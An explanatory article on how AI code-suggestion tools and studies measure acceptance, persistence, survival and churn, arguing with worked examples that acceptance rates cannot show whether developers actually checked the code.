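# Acceptance, editing and survival of AI code suggestions: what the logs show about developers' checking

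## What is recorded when a developer uses an AI code suggestion?

An AI code suggestion is code that a language model proposes to a developer. It may be the rest of the line under the cursor, a function in a chatbot's reply, or an agent's changes across a dozen files. Tools that deliver suggestions, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, also keep logs. When a suggestion appears or a developer accepts one, the tool can record a time-stamped event and send it to the vendor's server. This automatic record is called telemetry. Most software teams also have a record that is independent of the vendors, because they keep their code in a version control system, usually Git. It stores every saved set of changes (a commit) with its author, its date and the lines it adds and removes.

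Companies use these records to judge whether the tools are worth their price, and researchers use them to learn how people work with AI. The best-known figure is the acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that developers accept. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* presents it to administrators as a sign of whether suggestions are "relevant and trusted". But an acceptance is a key press, which doesn't show whether the developer trusted the suggestion. A developer who presses Tab without reading can leave the same event in the log as one who reads the line and finds nothing wrong. Whether other records can distinguish these cases depends on what they contain.

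### What it means to accept

In the simplest case, inline completion, the developer pauses while typing and sees dimmed "ghost text" after the cursor. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, Tab inserts the whole suggestion, Escape dismisses it, and other commands insert only the next word or line. VS Code also offers "next edit suggestions", which propose a change elsewhere in the file. For these, the first Tab moves the cursor to the proposed change and the second accepts it. Tab works differently in Apple's editor Xcode, where, according to GitHub, it accepts the first line of a Copilot suggestion and Option+Tab accepts the whole suggestion.

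When a chat panel answers a request with blocks of code, the developer has to move the code into the program. GitHub counts any use of the built-in buttons (apply to file, insert at cursor, insert into terminal or copy) as an acceptance, so clicking Copy counts even if the developer never pastes the code. GitHub does not count code that the developer selects with the mouse, copies with Ctrl+C and pastes into the program.

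The word "accepted" fits coding agents' edits least well. An agent carries out a task over several steps, editing files and running commands, and much of the time the developer sees the code only after it is in the file. VS Code has Keep and Undo buttons for some agents' edits, but the pending edits are already on disk and Keep only clears their pending mark, according to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*. Staging a file, the usual step before a commit, keeps its edits automatically. For some other agents in VS Code, including Claude and Codex, the developer gets a diff (a view of old and new lines) to review but no Keep button. VS Code can also accept edits automatically after a set delay, though this option is off by default, according to its *AI settings reference*. A thread on Cursor's user forum, *Cursor 3.5.17 removed Keep/Undo and applies Agent changes directly*, is about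 a similar mode in Cursor called "Auto Keep".

Claude Code's permission system logs a decision, accept or reject, for each use of an editing tool. An older edition of Anthropic's monitoring guide lists "config" as one possible source of that decision. In that case, "accept" reflects a setting, and nobody looked at that particular edit before it went through.

Some agents work on a remote machine and submit a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before merging it into the project. The closest equivalent to acceptance is then the merge, which may happen days later and be done by someone who didn't request the code.

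### From request to later change

The tool makes several automatic decisions before a suggestion appears. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study of Copilot from inside GitHub, starts its chain of events with the "opportunity", a moment when the editor determines that a completion might be appropriate, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes what happens next in the current editor. The extension first checks whether the developer is typing out an earlier suggestion and, if so, keeps showing it. Otherwise, it looks for a stored suggestion, then for a request from the previous keystroke that is still running. If it finds none of these, it assembles a prompt from the open files and sends it to the model. It then cleans up the output and decides whether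 to show one line or several. These steps affect the number of suggestions shown, which is the denominator of the acceptance rate, and the developer has little control over them.

The tool can log when a suggestion appears on the screen, but not whether the developer reads it. The closest substitute is dwell time, the interval between the suggestion's display and the developer's first action. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a completion tool called Clover to record such details and gave it to a programming class at Temple University. Dwell time averaged 12.2 seconds across the 55 students in the analysis. A student might have spent that time reading the suggestion, reading the task description, or doing neither.

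Tools record acceptance better than any other event, but a log of Tab presses misses the times when someone reads the ghost text and types it out by hand. Hutchison and colleagues call this a "slow accept" and saw it at least once from 34 of the 55 students, though only 1.3 times per student on average. A tool that counts only Tab presses would record these suggestions as ignored.

After a developer accepts a suggestion, it is ordinary text in a file. Ziegler and colleagues had Copilot check after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds whether the text was still there and how much of it had changed. Clover separates accept-then-modify from accept-then-delete if the change immediately follows acceptance. Both logs record that the text changed, but not why. The developer may have found a bug, preferred another variable name, or given up on the whole approach.

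When a developer commits code, the record moves from the AI tool to the version history. Git stores the name of the person who committed each line, but not whether that person typed it, accepted it from Copilot or pasted it from a website. Anyone studying AI-written code therefore has to infer which committed lines came from an AI tool. This step is called attribution, and its result depends on the matching method.

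Code review leaves more detailed records, including comments, approvals and times. GitHub reports how many pull requests received a review on a given day, the median minutes from creation to merge, and how many of the reviewers' suggested changes were applied. An approval counts as one review whether the reviewer read the code for an hour or glanced at it. The difference might show up in the minutes to merge, but those also include nights, meetings and waiting. VS Code has a "Mark as Reviewed" button for an agent's files, which comes closer to a record of checking than anything else here, although it still relies on developers to report their own checking accurately.

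Once the code is in the project, the version history shows every later commit that alters or removes the line. It seldom shows whether the line was wrong, unless whoever made the change wrote that in the commit message. It can connect the change to an AI suggestion only if someone had already recorded that the line came from one.

### The basic measures

The first measure uses only the beginning of this chain:

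acceptance rate = accepted suggestions ÷ shown suggestions

Partial acceptances blur it slightly. GitHub's *Glossary* (2024) put full and partial ones together in the numerator, so that taking one word of a ten-line suggestion weighed as much as taking all ten lines. Counting characters avoids this. Characters accepted is the total length of the text that entered the file through acceptances, and from it follows

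AI share of new code = accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + characters typed by hand)

The same share exists for lines at the commit, with AI lines over all lines, and there it inherits every error of the attribution.

Persistence concerns what happens in the minutes after acceptance. For a waiting time t,

exact persistence = accepted suggestions unchanged after t ÷ accepted suggestions

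lenient persistence = accepted suggestions mostly unchanged after t ÷ accepted suggestions

The usual test of whether code is "mostly unchanged" is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. A program calculates it by filling in a grid. Cell d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of the old text and the first j characters of the new one, so the last cell is the distance between the full texts. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers: d(i−1, j) + 1 for a deletion, d(i, j−1) + 1 for an insertion, and d(i−1, j−1) plus 1 if the two characters differ or plus 0 if they match.

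Ziegler and colleagues call a suggestion mostly unchanged if the distance is below 33%, presumably of the length of the accepted text. An unchanged suggestion has a distance of zero and passes both the exact and the lenient test, so lenient persistence can never be lower than exact persistence.

Edit distance measures characters, and characters are a poor guide to meaning. Take this line of 39 characters:

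`for (int i = 0; i <= items.length; i++)`

Suppose an assistant suggests the Java loop `for (int i = 0; i <= items.size(); i++)`, which runs one step past the end of the list. Changing `<=` to `<` fixes the bug with an edit distance of 1, under 3% of the line. Renaming `items` to `orders` has an edit distance of 4, about 10% of the line, and doesn't change the behaviour if the rest of the code also calls the list `orders`. So an edit that shows a developer caught a bug can be smaller than one that only changes a name.

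Survival asks the same question as persistence over a much longer time, and about lines in the repository:

survival at time t = AI lines still unmodified t after the merge ÷ AI lines merged at least t ago

Churn is the share of new lines that somebody changes or removes within a short period, often two weeks. When both are measured on the same lines from the time of the merge, two-week churn equals one minus two-week survival. Vendors also have their own measures, such as the "Keep Rate" for Cursor's agent, which Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*.

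### What the vendors' dashboards count

A manager who opens a dashboard sees labels such as "lines accepted" but not these formulas, so they may not know whether the number goes down when a developer later deletes the code.

Anthropic defines lines accepted in Claude Code as all lines that users accepted in their sessions, and adds that the number "does not track subsequent deletions". The number of lines accepted can far exceed the number kept. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells dashboards for such metrics, gives the example of an engineer who accepts 200 generated lines on the way to a 10-line pull request. The page's accept rate also differs from Copilot's. Swarmia divides accepted actions by accepted plus rejected actions, so the rate covers only actions that the developer explicitly accepted or rejected. For inline completion, the denominator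 also includes suggestions that the developer ignored and typed past. A rate of 90% for an agent and 30% for inline completion therefore would not show that developers like the agent three times as much.

GitHub's current reports give separate totals for lines added and lines deleted, but no single figure for lines accepted. The total for lines added combines accepted completions, applied chat blocks and agent edits, while the total for lines deleted currently includes only agent edits. If a developer accepts fifty lines and then removes them with the backspace key, all fifty still count as added and none count as deleted.

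Agents complicate these totals further because they do not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, according to GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics*. In that page's sample record, agent edits added 2,342 lines and deleted 947, and the acceptance count is zero. GitHub also leaves agent edits out of the count of suggested lines, so an acceptance rate calculated as lines added divided by lines suggested would be about 2,700% in this sample.

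Cursor records the use of AI code in two ways. The first is a log of suggestions and acceptances as they happen. For Cursor's inline tool, Tab, *Usage Analytics* counts suggestions regardless of their length, and for the agent it counts lines. The second is a comparison with commits, in which Cursor stores a signature of each AI line on the developer's machine and checks these signatures against the lines that the same person later commits. AI lines that the developer deletes before committing have no match, so they are not counted. This method can also miss AI lines that the developer kept, because an automatic formatter can rearrange a line and destroy the match.

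Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* computes non-AI lines as the total minus the lines Cursor matches to AI output, with a floor of zero. The non-AI count includes lines a person typed, but also reformatted AI lines and presumably anything pasted from another company's chatbot, so it can overstate how much code was written without AI.

To identify AI-written code, Anthropic compares the lines added by a merged pull request with Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it. The comparison ignores differences in spacing, quotation marks and capitalization. Anthropic does not count empty lines, lone brackets, machine-generated files or code that developers have rewritten by more than 20%. It calls the result deliberately conservative, which seems fair as a description of quantity. But the 20% limit makes the data less useful for studying how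 developers check AI code, because it excludes the code they reworked most and keeps the code they changed little or not at all.

JetBrains, which makes several widely used editors, also calculates its AI contribution rate from committed lines. It describes its "AI code acceptance rate" as accepted suggestions out of the total number of generated lines. Taken literally, this mixes units by dividing suggestions by lines.

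Comparisons over time can also mislead, because an increase in the month of a software update may come from the update itself. Until a change in mid-2026, the reports for Copilot's command-line tool always gave suggested lines as zero, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), and older versions of the tool could count the same edit twice. Cursor warned that versions before 1.5 undercounted accepted lines, suggested lines and accepted Tabs. Developers who use old editors or have switched telemetry off may be missing from the data; Swarmia's *GitHub Copilot usage metrics* mentions the telemetry problem.

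### One log, many numbers

In a hypothetical working session, a tool shows a developer 100 inline suggestions. The developer accepts 30 of them, 1,000 characters in all, and types another 4,000 characters by hand. The tool checks each accepted suggestion ten minutes later and records 18 as unchanged, 6 as lightly edited and 6 as gone.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
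| AI share of new characters | 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 4,000) | 20% |
| Exact persistence at ten minutes | 18 ÷ 30 | 60% |
| Lenient persistence at ten minutes | (18 + 6) ÷ 30 | 80% |
| Accepted and kept, out of all shown | (18 + 6) ÷ 100 | 24% |

The session's acceptance rate is close to the 27% that Ziegler and colleagues found among Copilot's users in early 2022. It could be much lower under Clover's definitions, because Hutchison and colleagues count a suggestion as rejected if the developer edits or deletes it right after pressing Tab. If the developer made all 12 changes that quickly, the rate would be 18%.

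Deletions also change the AI share. Suppose the six deleted suggestions were of average length, so that 200 of the 1,000 AI characters are gone, and that the light edits did not change the amount of text and everything typed by hand stayed. AI text then makes up 800 of the remaining 4,800 characters, or about 17%. A dashboard that ignores later deletions would still show 20%.

The cut-offs also affect how suggestions are counted. If two of the six light edits changed a quarter of the text, the 33% rule would class both suggestions as mostly unchanged and include them in the 24 kept. Anthropic's 20% rule, applied to this session, would count both as the developer's own code.

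To measure survival, the log has to continue past the ten minutes. Suppose each of the 24 kept suggestions is a single line, and all of them reach the main branch with the AI label intact. If developers change 3 of the lines within two weeks of the merge and another 9 by the end of the first year, churn is 3 out of 24, or 12.5%, and survival at one year is 12 out of 24, or 50%.

The other 70 suggestions appear only in the denominators. The log would be the same whether the developer read each one and rejected it for a reason or kept typing without looking.

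## How often do developers accept suggestions, and what moves the rate?

Most published acceptance rates for inline completion fall between 20% and 40%. They vary partly because some developers accept far more suggestions than others, and developers tend to accept more after months of use. The rest of the variation comes from each company having its own rules for which suggestions count as shown and which count as accepted.

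### GitHub's survey of 2022

Ziegler and colleagues measured the 27% acceptance rate in early 2022, while studying whether anything in Copilot's logs matched what developers said about their own productivity. Copilot was then a free technical preview. The researchers emailed 17,420 users and asked how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with twelve statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". They averaged each person's twelve answers to get a productivity score. The paper's introduction gives 2,631 responses, but the methods section and tables use the 2,047 that the researchers could link to editor logs from the four weeks up to 12 February.

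In those weeks the average respondent saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Many of the accepted ones soon changed:

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Of all the measures in the study, the acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the productivity score, at 0.24. Persistence had almost none. For the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged, the correlation was 0.06 after 30 seconds and 0.00 after ten minutes; the lenient version went from 0.07 to 0.04. Persistence looks better if the denominator is all shown suggestions, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23, but that quantity has the acceptance rate inside it:

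mostly unchanged ÷ shown = (accepted ÷ shown) × (mostly unchanged ÷ accepted)

The second factor has so little correlation of its own that the first probably supplies nearly all of it.

The result surprised Ziegler and colleagues. They argue that a suggestion can help as a template even if the developer rewrites it, whereas a correct but obvious line saves only a few keystrokes. That is plausible, but they measured how productive developers felt. A developer who likes Copilot may accept suggestions more readily and also rate their own productivity higher, whether or not they finish any sooner. The paper cites an earlier experiment with 25 participants in which Copilot had no measurable effect on completion time, although the participants liked it.

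The correlation of 0.24 is also weak, which means that the acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variance in the scores. The researchers didn't test whether the accepted code was correct, so the study cannot show that people who accepted more got better code, or that they had looked at it. The researchers point out that a faulty Tab key could accept 80% of suggestions without making the developer more productive. Their sample was selective too. Only about 12% of the people they emailed ended up in the analysis, all of them had agreed to receive messages from GitHub, and they accepted slightly more than Copilot's users as a whole.

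### Who accepts more, and when

The 27% is all acceptances divided by all suggestions shown. The mean of the respondents' individual rates was 26% and the median 24%, so people who saw many suggestions must have accepted a somewhat larger share than people who saw few. Across all users, acceptance was higher in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript.

The acceptance rate also varied with the time of day and week. Among users in the United States, it was 21.2% on weekdays between 7 am and 4 pm Pacific time, 23% in the evenings and at night, and 23.5% at weekends. When Ziegler and colleagues tried to predict a user's rate from their working pattern, whether the user normally worked at that time mattered, but the hour itself hardly did. People who usually programmed on weekdays accepted a smaller share of suggestions in a rare Saturday session. So the weekend rate is higher mainly because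 different people are programming then, probably on different projects.

GitHub's next large analysis, *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), used the logs of 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted nearly 30% of suggestions on average. The rate rose over the first six months of use. The report shows this rise only in a chart, but ITPro's article *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted* gives the values as 28.9% in the first three months, 32.1% in the next three and close to 34% in the sixth month.

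Such a rise could appear without anyone changing their behaviour, if people who dislike the tool stop using it and the enthusiasts remain. Dohmke and colleagues partly address this in an appendix, where they model the number of acceptances while holding the number of suggestions shown constant. The upward trend remains when they compare each user only with that user's own earlier record, so dropouts alone can't explain it. Better AI models could explain it, and the report attributes the growth partly to product improvements.

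The same report splits users into five groups by how active they were on GitHub before they started using Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions, and the most active fifth accepted 26.2%. The report calls the least active users less experienced, but it measures only GitHub activity, so a veteran developer who kept their code elsewhere would also be in that group.

*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports a much steeper rise at a company that introduced its own coding assistant, DeputyDev, in March 2025. Acceptance went from 4.7% to 38.0% over six months, or to 48.3% if code that developers copied also counts. Only about 4% of the company's engineers used the tool in the first month, so comparing the early and later rates can't separate learning from the arrival of new users. The paper presents these numbers as a sign of sustained quality, but an acceptance rate alone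 can't establish that.

### What past acceptance predicts

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied individual decisions to accept or reject suggestions. They used six months of logs from a large, unnamed technology company's in-house assistant, covering 66,239 suggestions to 113 developers on 12 projects. They compared the accepted suggestions with the rejected ones on more than 50 features of the developer, the project and the moment. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and its Cliff's delta reached 0.147 in either direction. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted suggestion has a higher value for a feature than a randomly chosen rejected one, minus the probability of the reverse.

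Among the factors that met the threshold, developers accepted suggestions more often when they had accepted a larger share in the preceding seven days, and when others on the project had done so. Acceptance was also more common with longer gaps between suggestions, longer waits for the text to appear, less code before the cursor in the project, and older versions of the editor. The suggestion's length, its similarity to the code above it, the time of day and whether it was a workday did not meet the threshold. A gap of two percentage points like the one in GitHub's data would be far too small to meet it, so the two findings on time of day are compatible.

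Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the first 80% of the logs and tested it on the last 20%. It predicted 97.3% of the decisions correctly, but always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, because the published precision and recall imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test set. The researchers also tested the network on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where always predicting rejection would score 50%, and it scored 92.2%.

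Eleven of the network's twelve inputs are averages or totals from the developer's or project's history, and the twelfth is the editor version. None describes the suggested code. When the researchers removed the developer's past acceptance ratio, accuracy on the first test set fell from 97.3% to 90.8%. Removing the editor version lowered it to 89.9%, about the accuracy of always predicting rejection. The company kept its model versions confidential, so the editor version stands in for them. The company attributes the lower acceptance in newer editors to libraries having changed while the model still relied on older training data. The editor version could also be a proxy for a particular month or team.

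Last week's acceptances could predict the next one so well for several reasons. Some developers may habitually press Tab. Others may have repetitive work that the model does well from week to week, or may have learned to pause where it tends to be right. Jiang and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which satisfaction leads to more use and more trust, but the log is equally compatible with the other explanations. That a network can predict a decision without the code doesn't prove that the developer made the decision without reading it, because a careful reader whose suggestions are nearly always good and a careless one who accepts everything are both easy to predict.

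A team's acceptance rate can change over time because some developers start seeing a larger share of the suggestions. Suppose one developer accepts 10% of suggestions and another 40%, and each sees 100 in a month. The team's rate is 25%. If the second developer sees 300 the next month and the first still sees 100, the rate rises to (10 + 120) ÷ 400, or 32.5%, although neither developer's own rate has changed. The network could also raise the rate, because it is meant to hide suggestions that the developer would probably reject, and hidden suggestions aren't counted.

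### How the counting rules change the rate

*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers at Meta accepted 22% of suggestions from CodeCompose, an assistant the company rolled out to them in spring 2023. The figure covers 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 people. It excludes suggestions shown for less than 750 milliseconds, which engineers would hardly have had time to take in. The exclusion is sensible, but it almost certainly raises the rate, since few people accept a suggestion that disappears that quickly while they type.

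CodeCompose supplied 8% of the characters that engineers entered, not counting large pastes. That share is much lower than the acceptance rate, and the two measures rank programming languages differently. Engineers accepted 22% of suggestions in Python and 17% in Rust, the lowest rate of the nine languages, but the tool's share of the code was 8% in Python and 9% in Rust.

Dohmke and colleagues found that developers accept about 30% of suggestions, then write, without explaining the change of measure, that Copilot contributes approximately 30% of code. They treat this as a 30% gain in productivity, which by 2030 would be equivalent to 15 million extra developers and add as much as $1.5 trillion to the world economy. At Meta, developers accepted 22% of suggestions, but accepted suggestions made up 8% of code, so treating the two measures as the same would have overstated the tool's share of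 code.

The length of suggestions matters too. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Dasdan, Bakal and colleagues, 2025) reports acceptance by suggestion and by line for the same 26 days in November and December 2024. Developers at ZoomInfo, a business-data company with about 400 of them, accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines. An acceptance therefore added roughly 60% as many lines as the average suggestion offered. Either the developers preferred short suggestions or they took only the beginning of long ones. The 33% doesn't show which, because it counts a partly accepted suggestion as accepted. The company's two main editors had similar rates per suggestion, but the rate per line was about 50% higher in VS Code, where suggestions were shorter, than in the JetBrains editors.

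ZoomInfo's overall acceptance rate is 33%, yet none of its twelve most used languages had a rate above about 32%. One likely reason is that the overall figure is a mean of daily rates, so quiet weekend days count as much as busy weekdays, and acceptance at ZoomInfo, as at GitHub, tended to be higher at weekends. Dasdan and colleagues say they don't know why.

A hypothetical log illustrates how much such choices can change the result. A tool displays 1,000 suggestions, 600 of one line and 400 of five lines. The developer types past 300 of the short ones, each of which disappears in under 750 milliseconds. Of the rest, the developer accepts 150 short suggestions and 30 long ones in full, takes only the first line of another 30 long ones, presses Escape on 90 and ignores the others. In total, the tool offers 2,600 lines and the developer accepts 330.

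| Counting rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any acceptance, out of all shown | 210 ÷ 1,000 | 21% |
| Any acceptance, out of those shown for at least 750 ms | 210 ÷ 700 | 30% |
| Full acceptances only, out of all shown | 180 ÷ 1,000 | 18% |
| Lines accepted, out of lines shown | 330 ÷ 2,600 | 13% |
| Any acceptance, out of explicit decisions | 210 ÷ (210 + 90) | 70% |

Other ways of counting would widen the range of acceptance rates further. In 2022, GitHub's average respondent accepted 504 suggestions, which were 27% of those shown but only about 4% of the 13,085 opportunities that the editor detected. A study of Ansible Lightspeed, an assistant for automation scripts, uses a stricter count of acceptances that leaves out suggestions the developer soon rewrites.

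Product design can change the acceptance rate, just as a change in the formula can. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a company could cut each suggestion in two and offer the second half only after the first is accepted. A developer who would have accepted 30 of 100 whole suggestions now sees 100 first halves and accepts 30, then sees 30 second halves and accepts them all. The rate rises from 30% to 60 ÷ 130, or 46%, for the same code. Repetition can lower the rate, because one unwanted suggestion can count as two if it is shown again. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an experiment with a rule that stops ghost text from coming back in another form after a developer has ignored it.

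This is why CodeCompose's 22% and Copilot's 33% at ZoomInfo don't show that Copilot was the better tool. The rate is more useful for comparing versions of one product. The experiments in that 2026 paper randomly assign users to different versions, mostly for one or two weeks, so the counting rule and the mix of users are the same in each group. Any difference in the rate then has to come from the change being tested. Even so, that change might raise the rate without helping anyone, as splitting suggestions does.

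### Acceptance rates for coding agents

Most published acceptance figures for coding agents count pull requests, and they vary far more than the rates for inline completion. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests, against 91.0% of pull requests by people. A person has usually asked for the agent's work and had a chance to drop it before submitting it, so the 83.8% leaves out work rejected at that earlier stage.

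*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that repairs failing tests. Engineers accepted and merged 25.5% of the nearly 1,600 changes that the agent published over three months. The paper compares this with the 21% and 22% that earlier work reported for completion in the editor, and notes that repairing a test is much harder than completing a line. The rates are also hard to compare because a second model had removed weak repairs before any engineer saw them, and because a repair addresses an existing task, whereas most inline suggestions arrive unrequested.

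The circumstances in which developers receive a suggestion can matter as much as its content. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements Based on Stack Overflow* (2025) cites an acceptance rate of 74.56% for B-Assist, a repair tool at the financial data company Bloomberg. B-Assist shows its patches in open pull requests to the engineers who know the code best. The study's researchers sent unsolicited improvements, taken from edits on the programming forum Stack Overflow, to projects whose maintainers didn't know them. The maintainers had accepted 12 of the 57 improvements (21.1%), and some were still awaiting review.

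Acceptance rates can differ greatly between agents, even for one kind of task. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' changes meant to make software faster. In library projects, maintainers accepted 87% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 68% from Copilot, 17% from Cursor and 9% from Cognition's Devin. The agents ranked similarly in other kinds of project, so project type doesn't explain the differences. But the agents' users may differ in how carefully they select what they submit, and a single repository can shift a rate. In projects that combine a server with client programs, maintainers accepted 37 of Copilot's 50 changes (74%). Without FrostWire, a file-sharing project that accepted 15 of 16, the rate is 22 of 34 (65%).

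## Why can trust and careful checking produce the same acceptance rate?

Two teams can use the same tool, under the same counting rule, and reach the same acceptance rate in opposite ways. The rate combines three quantities: how good the suggestions are, how often developers accept the good ones and how often they accept the bad ones. Call a suggestion right if its code does what the task requires, and wrong if it doesn't. Let q be the share of suggestions that are right, h the chance that a developer accepts a right one, and f the chance that a developer accepts a wrong one. The acceptance rate a is then

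a = q·h + (1 − q)·f

A log gives a. It doesn't give q, h or f, because nothing in it marks which suggestions were right.

Suppose each team sees 1,000 suggestions, of which 600 are right, so q = 0.6. The careful team accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 10% of the wrong ones. The indifferent team ignores correctness and accepts 58% of each kind.

| | Careful team | Indifferent team |
|---|---|---|
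| Right suggestions accepted | 540 of 600 | 348 of 600 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 40 of 400 | 232 of 400 |
| Acceptance rate | 58% | 58% |
| Wrong share of what the team accepted | 7% | 40% |

Measuring q, for example by testing a sample of the suggestions, would not show which team trusts the suggestions and which checks them carefully. If q is 0.6, an acceptance rate of 58% could come from a team that accepts 97% of the right suggestions and none of the wrong ones. It could also come from a team that accepts only 30% of the right suggestions and all of the wrong ones, in which case 69% of the suggestions it accepts are wrong.

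Now suppose the vendor improves the model and q rises to 0.9. The careful team's acceptance rate rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, while the indifferent team's stays at 58%. A manager who treats the rate as a measure of trust would conclude that the careful developers now trust the tool more, although they check exactly as they did before.

The formula can also be written as a = f + q·(h − f), so the rate follows the quality of the suggestions only to the extent that h and f differ. Someone who knew q before and after the update could use this to work out h and f. For the careful team, h − f is (0.82 − 0.58) ÷ (0.9 − 0.6), or 0.8, which is correct. But the calculation assumes that people behave the same way after the update, and a better tool may well make them relax. Suppose the careful team starts accepting half of the wrong suggestions, with h still at 0.9. Its rate is then 86%,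 and the same calculation puts f at 0.02, when it has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. Because wrong suggestions are now rarer, they make up only 6% of what the team accepts, slightly less than before, so counting bugs wouldn't reveal the change either.

### Telling right suggestions from wrong ones

The difference h − f measures discrimination, or how much a developer's decisions depend on whether the code is right. It is 0.8 for the careful team and zero for the indifferent one. It also matches the aim that *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues, 2025) sets for developers, which is to let "good" code into the code base and keep "bad" code out.

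One drawback of h − f is that it also changes with how willing a developer is to accept anything at all. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that every suggestion makes some impression of quality on the developer, that right suggestions look better on average, and that the developer accepts whatever looks better than some threshold. If the impressions made by right and wrong suggestions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves is

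d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The careful team's d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. If its members become stricter and accept only 60% of right suggestions, the model predicts that they will accept about 1% of wrong ones. Then h − f falls from 0.8 to 0.59 and the acceptance rate from 58% to 36%, but d′ is still 2.56, because the developers are as good as ever at seeing which code is right. The threshold is closer to what people usually mean by trust, though a developer may also set it low because mistakes are cheap in a prototype.

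Neither h − f nor d′ shows how anyone checked. Suppose 90% of right suggestions are one line long and 90% of wrong ones are longer. A developer who accepts every one-line suggestion and rejects the rest, without reading any of them, has h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the same as the careful team. Another developer who reads every suggestion slowly but doesn't know the language well enough to see the mistakes may accept right and wrong code at the same rate, and so look indifferent.

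Researchers who study trust in machines often ask whether it is calibrated, meaning that it fits what the machine can do. Comparing a with q is not a reliable test of this, because both teams accept 58% of suggestions, close to the 60% that are right, but the indifferent team's match is a coincidence. Lee and See's influential 2004 model of trust in automation also includes resolution, which is how strongly trust responds to a change in the system's capability. The behavioural counterpart would be how strongly acceptance responds to quality, and this measure does reflect the difference between the teams. Estimating it also requires knowing which suggestions are right, so some researchers plant errors themselves.

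### Accepting first and checking later

In the formula, acceptance is a single decision, made when the developer presses Tab. But developers can't compile or run ghost text until it is in the file, so they may accept it to test it. Suppose a developer accepts all 1,000 suggestions, reads and runs each one, and then deletes 60 right ones and 360 wrong ones. That leaves 540 right suggestions and 40 wrong ones, the same as the careful team's result. At the moment of acceptance, though, h = f = 1 for this developer, just as for someone who accepts everything and never looks at it again.

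So h and f depend on when the researcher counts. If the log treats a quick deletion as a rejection, as Clover does, the rate reflects some of this later checking. It does not reflect checking that leaves the code unchanged, which researchers can find only by observing developers at work. Other developers check before accepting. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023), an interview study, lists "validate before accepting suggestions" among its themes. A log that combines both kinds of developer gives a single acceptance rate, although some acceptances mean "I think this is right" and others mean "I'd like to try this".

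The person who accepts the code may also be leaving the checking to other people or to automated tests. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) call one version of this "trust laundering", in which developers with little faith in the assistant's output rely on reviews and tests to catch its errors. Consistent with this, Google researchers Storer, DeBellis and colleagues (2024) report in *Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence* that developers who thought their organisation's code review and testing were rigorous seemed to trust generative AI more.

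Relying on tests to catch wrong suggestions isn't necessarily careless. If the indifferent team's tests catch 90% of its 232 wrong suggestions, about 23 get through, fewer than the 40 that get through on the careful team without tests. With the same tests, the careful team would let through 4. The harm from accepting suggestions without reading them therefore depends on what happens to the code afterwards, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

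### What a low rate can mean

Low rates are just as ambiguous. Each of these hypothetical developers accepts 20% of suggestions:

| Developer | q | h | f | Wrong share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets poor suggestions and checks them well | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 10% |
| Gets good suggestions but distrusts the tool | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Gets good suggestions but seldom wants them | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1% |
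| Types past most suggestions and accepts the rest unread | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% |

The developer who distrusts the tool and the one who seldom wants its suggestions have identical numbers, so we couldn't tell them apart even if we knew q, h and f exactly. A developer may reject a correct suggestion because they have already decided what to type, or because it solves the problem in a way that doesn't suit the project. Jiang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which developers expected generated code to fit their own coding style. Someone who rejects correct code for that reason has a lower h, even though they haven't misjudged whether the code works.

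The developer in the last row does no checking but has a low acceptance rate, which is easy to mistake for a sign of caution.

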